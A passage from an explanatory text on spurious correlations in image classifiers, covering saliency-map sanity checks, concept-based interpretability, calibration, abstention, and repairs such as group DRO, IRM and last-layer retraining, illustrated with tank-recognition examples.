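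Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures to check the explanation. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer labelled it a horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the network. The paper shows this only in example pictures, so it does not show how often the label would change. The tag also cannot explain the whole score on horses, since most horse pictures did not have one. In many of those, the model used the hurdles at riding competitions.

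The network had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. It needed square pictures, so the software filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. On aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. They found it only when a program grouped the heat maps by similarity and the aeroplanes fell into distinct clusters. Changing how the software filled the borders then strongly affected the network's output.

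Researchers call such classifiers "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that they are very difficult to expose without explanations, and that a heat map of a single picture can sometimes be enough to expose one. The copyright tag supports this claim, but the blue borders show how easily a person can miss a shortcut even after looking through many heat maps.

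### Maps that ignore the network

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They gradually erased what an Inception-v3 network had learned from ImageNet by replacing its weights with random numbers, from the last layer back to the first. After each step, they made new heat maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

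Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as layers were randomized, but two other popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same maps throughout. Guided Backprop is a gradient map that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map to add detail. Maps from a third group of methods, including integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, but a viewer might not notice.

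In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new pictures, yet Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. An engineer could easily mistake that for a sensible explanation.

The researchers point out that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. To a viewer, an outline of a tank looks like a good reason for the label "tank." The problem also affects object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) ran the random-weights test on several detectors and found that one failed it with a variant of Guided Backprop.

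A map that passes these tests depends on the network's weights, but a person may still be unable to use it to find a shortcut.

### Finding a shortcut without being told

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether post hoc explanations reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding the signal to other pictures changed more than 85% of the labels to that class, and as clean if it changed fewer than 10%.

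They then compared heat maps using a similarity score. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean that two maps look weakly alike, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately alike, and above 0.75 very alike. These are the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
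| Clean model on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model used a shortcut.

On untagged X-rays, Guided Backprop produced almost the same maps for both models. The maps from the other methods differed more, but an engineer usually has no clean version of the model to compare with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

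The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the people about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
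|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw heat maps rated the shortcut model 3, one point lower than the clean one. The maps apparently made them somewhat suspicious, but a rating in the middle of the scale would not keep a faulty model out of service. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the shortcut model.

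Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how strongly a label depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example pictures. An engineer who suspects that a label depends on sand can collect pictures of sand and test for it, but TCAV won't identify sand as a factor if nobody has thought of it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It measures how much explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut. Both papers can be right, since a measurable difference may still be too subtle for a person to notice or interpret.

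### Concepts inside vision models

A heat map shows which pixels mattered to a decision, but not why they mattered. If a bright region covers the side of a railway wagon, the network could be using the wagon's shape, its colour or the graffiti painted on it. Newer methods are designed to identify which of these concepts the network used.

Many of them use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller model that rewrites a network's list of features as a sum of a few simpler components:

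x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

Here x is the list of features for one picture, each v is a component, each a is its strength in that picture, and b is a constant. Training forces most of the strengths to zero. *From What to How*, for example, used 30,000 components for CLIP but allowed only 64 to be active in any one picture. To find out what a component stands for, researchers look at the pictures in which it is strongest. If they all show sand, the component probably represents sand.

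The method then estimates how much each component contributed to a label and flags contributions that are unusually large:

z = (contribution in this picture − average contribution for the label) / standard deviation

The researchers inspected pictures with a value above 3 and found more than 220 cases in which CLIP gave a high score to the wrong label. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others involved writing in the picture or misleading surroundings.

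They also examined a skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. Two of its most influential components represented red or pink colouring in the background, which the classifier treated as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on all other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A heat map could have marked the reddish skin, but it would not have shown that the colour was the reason for the label.

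*BlueGlass* (2025) found a similar problem in Grounding DINO, an object detector. One component was most active where the picture showed a hand, and the detector sometimes reported a knife or mobile phone there even when the object was missing or unclear. A military detector with the same flaw might report a rifle in an empty hand.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), Chen, Li and Peng trace how concepts in a model's earlier layers contribute to concepts in later ones. For a picture of a school bus, CLIP's early layers contained concepts such as "blue" and "grid", later ones had wheels and windows, and the last had "working vehicle" and "school bus". To find shortcuts automatically, they looked for concepts that strongly influence a label but rarely appear in pictures of the object. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. *Spurious Features Everywhere*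 had already reported both, so these results mainly serve as a check on the method.

The researchers also tested whether the concepts they found affect the labels. A simple classifier on top of CLIP recognised 48% of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. After the researchers suppressed the concepts linked to the background, it recognised 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the gain depended on which concepts they suppressed.

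The automatic search has a weakness in target recognition because it treats a concept as legitimate if it has a strong influence and often appears with the object. Chen and colleagues combined three large photograph collections to make their counts less biased. An army whose tank pictures nearly all come from desert ranges has no such collection, so the search would class sand as a proper feature of tanks.

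It is also hard to tell whether a component represents what its name suggests. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, created pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching components responded. Of the measures they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished a trained autoencoder from one with random weights. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another, or with a score based on how well a language model's description of a component predicts when that component will be active. A component that an engineer has named "turret" may therefore respond partly to something else.

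### Calibration

Confidence scores raise a different question: how often is a label with a given confidence correct? A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p,

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

so that 80% of the labels with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort test pictures into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

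ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pictures in group b and N is the total. Take 100 boxes from a drone's video:

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 42 | 84% | 12 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 points

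This classifier is overconfident, most of all at its highest confidence scores. An operator who trusted every label scored above 90% would expect two errors in 50 labels but get eight.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by the same number before softmax. Dividing the scores 4, 2 and 1 by two lowers the confidence in "tank" from 84% to 63% without changing the label. Engineers choose the number that gives the best calibration on a set of labelled pictures, so the repair becomes less reliable as the pictures in use differ more from that set.

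A classifier can also have a low calibration error and still make serious mistakes. The tank classifier with two readings is perfectly calibrated on its training collection, because its weights reproduce the true probabilities. Yet it mislabels every tank on asphalt, with an average confidence of 71%. These tanks are rare enough that the many correct labels at similar confidence offset the errors.

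The same classifier shows what happens to calibration after a distribution shift:

| Where the classifier is used | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places like those in training | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Places where background and label are unrelated | 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| Places where the background always misleads | 0% | 71% | 71 points |

In the new places, shape and background point to different labels more often, so confidence falls. It falls much less than accuracy, because the formula for confidence still includes the old link between sand and tanks.

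Confidence scores from real classifiers can be informative, but they can also mislead. On randomly posed objects, the network tested by Alcorn and colleagues was typically less confident in its wrong labels than in its correct ones, so its scores were of some use. But the Air Force's experimental program produced an accuracy estimate of 90% when its actual accuracy was far lower. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease classifiers also show that good calibration on familiar cameras does not guarantee good calibration on a new one. No calibration results for a target recognition system in military service appear to be public.

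### High confidence far from the training data

One cause of overconfidence is that softmax depends on the size of the scores. Suppose an unfamiliar picture, perhaps one with unusually strong contrast, produces the same features as a typical tank but at two or three times the strength. The last layer multiplies features by fixed weights, so the scores grow in proportion:

| Strength of features | Tank | Truck | Bus | Confidence in "tank" |
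|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84.4% |
| Double | 8 | 4 | 2 | 98.0% |
| Triple | 12 | 6 | 3 | 99.7% |

A network can become more confident in a label as images become less like its training data. Many networks are built from units that pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Once an image is far enough from the training data, moving it farther in the same direction changes each label's score at a constant rate, so one label's lead usually keeps growing and its confidence approaches 100%.

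Pixel values have a maximum, so real pictures cannot be infinitely far from the training data, and many networks also rescale their features as they process a picture. In practice, confident errors probably come more often from pictures that share a few strong features with a familiar class.

Training also encourages large scores. Once a network labels every training picture correctly, doubling all its scores still lowers the error, from 0.17 to 0.02 for the tank in the table. The error formula does not penalise high confidence on pictures outside the collection.

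### Abstaining and flagging unfamiliar pictures

A system does not have to act on every label. It can abstain when confidence is below a threshold and send the picture to a person. If the tank classifier abstains below 90%, it gives a label only when shape and background agree:

| Where the classifier is used | Share of pictures labelled | Accuracy on those pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Places like those in training | 86% | 99.4% |
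| Places where background and label are unrelated | 50% | 90% |
| Places where the background always misleads | 10% | 0% |

In the middle case, abstaining raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, but users who expected one error in 170 labels would get one in ten. In the worst case, every label that passes the threshold is wrong. Engineers could also use the abstention rate to detect a change in conditions, since they would see it rise from 14% to 50% before anyone had checked a label.

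Confidence cannot flag the combine harvester, which got the same 84.4% as a real tank. Other measures keep information that softmax throws away. One is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

familiarity = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores is 4.2 for the tank, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, and −1.8 for the harvester, with scores of −2, −4 and −5, so a threshold of zero would separate them. Another approach measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures.

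Flags for unfamiliar images depend on the features the classifier has learned. A tank seen from overhead may not be flagged if the only feature it shows, a long plain rectangle, is common in the training data. A bus on sand is even harder to flag, because the training data contains a few such pictures and both sand and bus shapes are familiar on their own. The classifier mislabels the bus because it gives sand too much weight, which a test for unfamiliarity doesn't measure. These flags are therefore better suited to detecting data gaps than shortcuts.

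Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones pass as well. The miss rate varies widely with the test, because a cat is much easier to flag than a new model of tank. Even a fairly good flag can be tiring to use. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 boxes in a day's video show unfamiliar objects, and the flag misses 40% of them:

unfamiliar objects flagged = 60

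unfamiliar objects missed = 40

familiar objects flagged by mistake = 5% × 9,900 = 495

An analyst would have to check 555 boxes to find 60 unfamiliar objects, and 40 more would pass unchecked with ordinary labels. A stricter threshold would catch more of the unfamiliar objects but also produce more false alarms.

### Should explanation be required?

Dreyer and colleagues argue that in fields such as medicine and driving, it is often unacceptable to rely on a network's output without understanding how the network reached it, because a hidden shortcut can have serious consequences. They want engineers to be able to check a network's components, as they do with an aeroplane's. The horse classifier supports this view. Its test score was within about a point of that of the network it was compared with, and even a higher score would not have been reassuring, because the test pictures had the same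 tags as the training pictures.

The opposing view is that performance matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials had shown what it did. By this argument, an army should test a classifier on snow, new terrain, nets and ambulances, and judge it by the results. Tests on pixelated pictures did reveal large differences between D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks that ordinary test scores had not shown. A rule that only required an explanation for each label would also be easy to satisfy with a neat outline of the vehicle, which Guided Backprop can produce even for a network with random weights.

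Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can think of the right tests. Engineers who already suspect the background can change it and count the wrong labels, which is stronger evidence than a bright patch on a heat map. Otherwise, an explanation may help them see what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed both methods. They noticed the tag in the heat map, then confirmed that it mattered by editing the pictures.

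The case for requiring an explanation is weaker for a single decision in the field. An operator cannot remove the sand from under a vehicle and rerun the test, and most people in the 2022 study did not reject a faulty model after seeing explanations. Explanations seem more useful to engineers before deployment, when there is still time to check them.

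## Testing for spurious correlations and correcting them

An engineer who suspects that a classifier recognises tanks by the sand around them can test it on images of tanks away from sand. If the classifier fails, the engineer can change the training images, the loss function or the trained network.

### Holding out whole places

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling a collection of pictures before splitting it into training and test sets destroys information. Their example is a well-known collection of handwritten digits, whose makers mixed the writers to make the training and test sets alike. After the shuffle, nobody can check whether a pattern holds for every writer or only for some.

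A stricter test keeps all the pictures from some places out of training. With pictures from six areas, engineers can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each area has been the test area. If the six scores differ widely, accuracy depends heavily on the place, and the lowest score is a reasonable warning of how accurate the model might be in a new one. The drop in accuracy can be large, as it was on the ATRNet-STAR radar images described earlier.

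Engineers can hold out sensors and seasons in the same way. Splitting by place also prevents near-identical images from ending up in both the training and test sets. A drone can film the same parked truck in hundreds of frames, and a random split would put some of those frames in training and others in the test set.

Engineers also need a validation set to choose between versions of a classifier and to decide when to stop training. It should come from places that are in neither the training set nor the test set. If engineers instead pick the version that does best on the test places, some of its lead there will be due to luck.

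Whether a repair appears to work also depends on the test. Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods on their generated pictures of dogs. All six scored 98% to 99% on backgrounds like those in training. On the hardest version, with the backgrounds swapped, a ResNet-50 scored between 54% and 69% depending on the method.

### Scoring each group separately

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, but only 20% of the 500 that show tanks on asphalt.

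| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks on asphalt | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 9,400 | 98.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The small group produces 400 of the 500 errors. In an area where half of all vehicles were tanks on asphalt, accuracy would fall to about 59%.

Each group needs enough pictures to give a reliable estimate of accuracy. In a test set of 400, only 20 would show tanks on asphalt, and four correct labels out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 6% to 44%.

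Worst-group accuracy can also hide a cost. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that it trades off against precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct. Take a road with 50 tanks and 1,000 buses:

| | Tanks labelled "tank" | Buses labelled "tank" | Worst-group accuracy | Precision of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 30 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| After repair | 45 | 80 | 90% | 36% |

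The repair greatly improves worst-group accuracy, but it also puts eight times as many buses on the list of possible targets, so engineers should report both numbers.

### Finding failing groups without labels

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, replaced the manual labelling of backgrounds with automatic captions. A general captioning model describes every training picture, and a program collects the nouns and adjectives. For each class and each word, it then computes

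score = tanh |ln(accuracy with the word / accuracy without the word)|

The tanh function keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a classifier recognises 99% of the tanks whose captions mention sand and 20% of the others, "sand" scores 0.92. A word scores 0 if the recognition rate is the same with or without it in the caption.

On Waterbirds, the highest-scoring words for landbirds included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach", and those for waterbirds included "forest", "tree" and "branch". These words showed that the background was the shortcut. The researchers then grouped pictures with similar scores into three clusters, trained the network to predict both the cluster and the type of bird, and sampled equally from the clusters within each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% with ordinary training to 87.3%, and no step used background labels.

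The search can find only what the captions mention. Zheng and colleagues note that captions usually leave out size and orientation, which matter a great deal in overhead pictures. A captioning model trained on ordinary photographs may also be of little use for radar. They compute the score on the training pictures, but held-out pictures would be safer. A network that has memorised all the training pictures is 100% accurate on them whether or not their captions contain a given word, so every word would score zero.

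Just Train Twice, an older and simpler method, looks for exceptions by briefly training a network and collecting the pictures it mislabels. This assumes that a network early in training relies on the shortcut and mislabels pictures for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The method then trains a second network with those pictures repeated many times in its training data. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when the validation set had background labels, but only 62.5% without them, slightly below ordinary training.

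### Balancing the collection

The most direct fix is to photograph tanks on asphalt and buses on sand until the ground no longer predicts the label. In the tank example with two readings, the classifier would then use shape alone and be 90% accurate everywhere, which is five percentage points lower than before on the original ranges and streets.

If an army cannot take new pictures, it can balance its training data by discarding some of the pictures it has. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest. That left 56 pictures in each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training on the full set.

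This method needs a background label for every training picture. Balancing only the two kinds of bird, by sampling the rarer kind more often, scored 86.1% and does not need those labels in training.

Discarding 95% of a collection is less attractive when there are many labels. The network in this experiment had already been trained on a large set of photographs and had to distinguish only two labels. A classifier for 40 types of vehicle might lose its only images of some types.

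### Generated backgrounds and pixel guidance

Image generators can supply the missing combinations instead. A method called ALIA uses an image editor to change the scene around an object according to a written description. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) added 839 such pictures to Waterbirds, which raised accuracy from 62.2% to 71.4%.

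Varied backgrounds only make the shortcut less rewarding. They do not tell the network which part of the picture is the bird, although the editing process reveals roughly that. Nagano and colleagues compared each edited picture with its original. They treated the pixels that had changed a lot as background and the rest as the object, and then trained the network with an extra penalty:

error = ordinary error + α × Σ (∂y_c / ∂xᵢ)², summed over the background pixels i

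Here y_c is the score of the correct label, xᵢ is the value of a pixel and α sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient heat map only displays this derivative, whereas training with the penalty directly lowers the network's sensitivity to the background. Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 80.7%.

The method needs neither background labels nor hand-drawn outlines of the birds. The automatic outlines were often rough, but enlarging or shrinking the object region by 30% lowered the score by less than one point. In the related task of locating birds in pictures, the score was 65.1% with the correct regions, 60.5% with random regions, and 61.1% with a penalty on all pixels, so the gain came from identifying which pixels belonged to the object.

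These Waterbirds figures measure overall test accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the worst-group figures of other methods. The improvement was also much smaller on datasets without a deliberately built shortcut. Adding the penalty to ALIA raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.4% on camera-trap pictures of wild animals and from 71.7% to 72.0% on pictures of 200 bird species. In addition, a derivative measures the effect of small changes, so a network with a low penalty could still respond to a change of the whole background.

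### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, leaves the pictures alone and changes what training tries to minimise. Instead of the average error over all pictures, it lowers the average error of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of [(1/n_g) × Σ error(θ, picture i), summed over the pictures i in group g]

θ stands for all the network's weights, and n_g is the number of training pictures in group g. Sagawa and colleagues found that jumping from one worst group to the next made training unstable. Their version gives every group an importance q_g and adjusts it gradually:

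new q_g = q_g × exp(η × error of group g), rescaled so that all the q_g add up to 1

Suppose the four groups in the tank collection start with equal importance. The error is 0.05 for tanks on sand and for buses on asphalt, and 2.05 for each of the two rare groups. With η = 0.1, ten updates at those errors raise each rare group's importance to 44%, although each makes up only 2.5% of the pictures.

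At first, group DRO hardly worked on networks large enough to memorise their training data. Once a network labels every training picture correctly, all groups have almost no training error, so there is no worst group left to improve. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. On the worst group of celebrity photographs it reached 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

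Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights. With the penalty, group DRO rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training under the same penalty fell to 21.3%. When a network can no longer fit every training example, ordinary training concentrates the errors in the rare group.

They also added C/√n_g to each group's error, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. After a wider search for good settings, accuracy on the worst group reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

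Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture, though not for the pictures it meets in use.

### Rules that hold in every place

Developers can use invariant risk minimisation (IRM) without naming the spurious feature, as long as they have a record of where, or under what conditions, each training picture was taken.

A feature is probably spurious if its best weight changes from place to place. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of pictures from one country and 80% from another, while shape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures from both. The best weight for shape is 2.20 in both countries, but the best weight for the background is 2.94 in the first and 1.39 in the second. Ordinary training on equal numbers of pictures from each country would give the background a weight of 1.95, which is wrong for both.

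Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

R_e is the average error in place e, w is a number that multiplies all the network's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if scaling the scores slightly up or down would lower the error in some place. A classifier that uses only shape, with a weight of 2.20, has no penalty in either country.

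IRM can work only if the spurious correlation varies within the training data. If every tank picture comes from a similar desert, sand predicts the label as reliably as a turret does. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. It requires data from more places as the number of features grows, although they report that two places were often enough in experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that in the nonlinear case IRM can fail badly unless the test data are similar enough to the training data, even though it was invented to cope with dissimilar data.

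Measured gains have been modest. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. Lynch and colleagues found that on the generated dog images, IRM averaged 60.6% with a ResNet-18, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training, and 71.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 70.2% for ordinary training.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repaired networks after training. They trained a ResNet-50 normally on Waterbirds, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on pictures in which all four groups were equally common. They left the earlier layers, which compute the features, unchanged.

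The researchers built the balanced set from the 1,199 validation pictures by keeping the whole smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. They repeated the fit ten times with different draws and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method requires background labels only for the small balanced set, and a refit takes minutes even on more than a million pictures.

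The features had not changed, so the network must already have contained what it needed to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by showing networks the same kinds of bird on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy without refitting.

| Training pictures | Test on land and water | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
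| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions to the link between bird type and background recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as one trained on images with no backgrounds. Its reliance on backgrounds came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features.

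This changes the earlier account of simplicity bias, because a network can apparently compute a feature that has little or no influence on its output. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with two-part pictures. Some networks relied so completely on the easy half that their worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a new last layer trained on their features could still classify the hard half. This was unreliable only when the easy half predicted the label perfectly and the hard half was much harder, as with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck.

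Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds, gave the Waterbirds networks an advantage. The researchers found similar results on artificial images without pretraining, but a network may not have equally good features for telling a T-62 from a T-72. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

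If an army's classifier relies on sand, refitting is still an obvious thing to try, since a few hundred well-chosen pictures may be enough. Refitting helps less with a data gap, because if no training picture showed a tank from above, the network may have no feature that responds to that view.

### How the repairs compare

Published accuracies for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ so much that each repair should be judged against the figure from the same paper.

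| Repair | Extra labels needed | Ordinary training | After repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized groups | Background, training and validation | 85.5% | 89.1% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Drawing rare groups more often | Background, training and validation | 63.7% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Background, training and validation | 63.7% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
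| Group DRO | Background, training and validation | 69.1% | 78.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Background, training and validation | 85.5% | 87.1% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| IRM | Place or condition, training | 69.1% | 74.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| New last layer | Background, validation | 74.9% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Caption search | None | 66.4% | 87.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
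| Edited backgrounds and pixel guidance (overall accuracy) | None | 62.2% | 80.7% | Nagano and colleagues |

Group DRO gains 28 points in one paper, ten in another and less than two in a third. Much of the difference comes from how well ordinary training, the baseline, performs in each paper. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training as carefully as the methods they compared it with, trying 50 combinations of settings five times each. They chose the best settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. With this tuning alone, ordinary training reached 85.5%, above some published correction methods.

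They ran the same comparison on four datasets, two of images and two of text. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ordinary training, 74.1% for Just Train Twice, 78.8% for equal-sized groups and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead over equal-sized groups came from one of the text datasets. On the other three, discarding examples to equalize the groups did slightly better on average, and training was about seven times faster.

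Background labels mattered most for choosing between versions of a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy, which requires no background labels, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A method that uses no background labels in training may therefore still need them for choosing a version. As a partial solution, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst label, such as "tank" or "bus", works surprisingly well and requires no background labels.

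The same team trained more than 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others. They distinguish a spurious correlation from three other problems: a condition that is rare for every label, a label that is itself rare, and a condition that is missing from training altogether. Breaking the link between sand and tanks addresses the spurious correlation, but it may not help at all with images of snow if the training data contained none.

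### Shortcuts that a repair leaves or creates

Balancing a collection, group DRO and last-layer refitting can each correct for a feature such as terrain only after engineers have thought of it. Listing many suspected features also leaves many groups empty, because each feature multiplies the number of combinations, and no training method can lower the error on images missing from the data. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can still do well when the groups are only roughly right, which helps with imprecise group labels but not with a feature that nobody has considered.

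Correcting one spurious correlation can strengthen another. Suppose 5% of the tank pictures show tanks on asphalt, and all of those come from one military parade with crowds in the background. None of the bus pictures shows a crowd. After engineers balance the groups so that half the tank pictures show asphalt, the ground no longer predicts the label, but crowds now appear in 50% of the tank pictures instead of 5%, and still in none of the bus pictures. The corrected classifier might do well on an empty road but label a bus in a busy market as a tank.

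Zheng and colleagues repeat their search after each round of training because of this danger, though they describe the danger as a possibility and do not measure it. Shaya's radar experiment comes closer to measuring it, since adding steep views of some vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the others from that angle. After any repair, engineers should rerun all the group tests, including those that the old classifier passed.

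### What a test without errors establishes

Suppose a repaired classifier labels n pictures of ambulances and gets every one right. If its true error rate is p and the pictures are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 pictures without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 wrong labels for every 10,000 ambulances. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pictures without an error. A single error in n pictures raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

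This bound holds only if the pictures are independent. Three thousand video frames of ten ambulances are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten trials give a bound of 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30% because it is slightly too high for small n.) The bound also no longer holds if engineers find errors, correct them, and then get a clean result on the same pictures.

Each area where a classifier is tested also counts as a trial. If the classifier passes in each of five held-out areas, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar areas where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Lowering that bound to 10% takes about 30 areas, however many pictures each one supplies. The bound holds only if the areas are a random sample of those where the army will use the classifier, and an army seldom knows in advance where that will be.

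An upper bound on the error rate for a mixture of conditions does not apply to each condition separately. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 pictures from each of 20 groups, the 95% upper bound is 0.05% for the mixture but 1% for any one group. To be 95% sure about all 20 groups at once, engineers would have to use a bound of about 6/n for each group, where n is the number of pictures in that group. Here that is 2%.

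The error bound from a test applies only to the conditions tested. If a classifier labels 3,000 independent daylight pictures of ambulances without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% for ambulances in daylight but still 100% for ambulances at night.

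## From a wrong label to a wrong target

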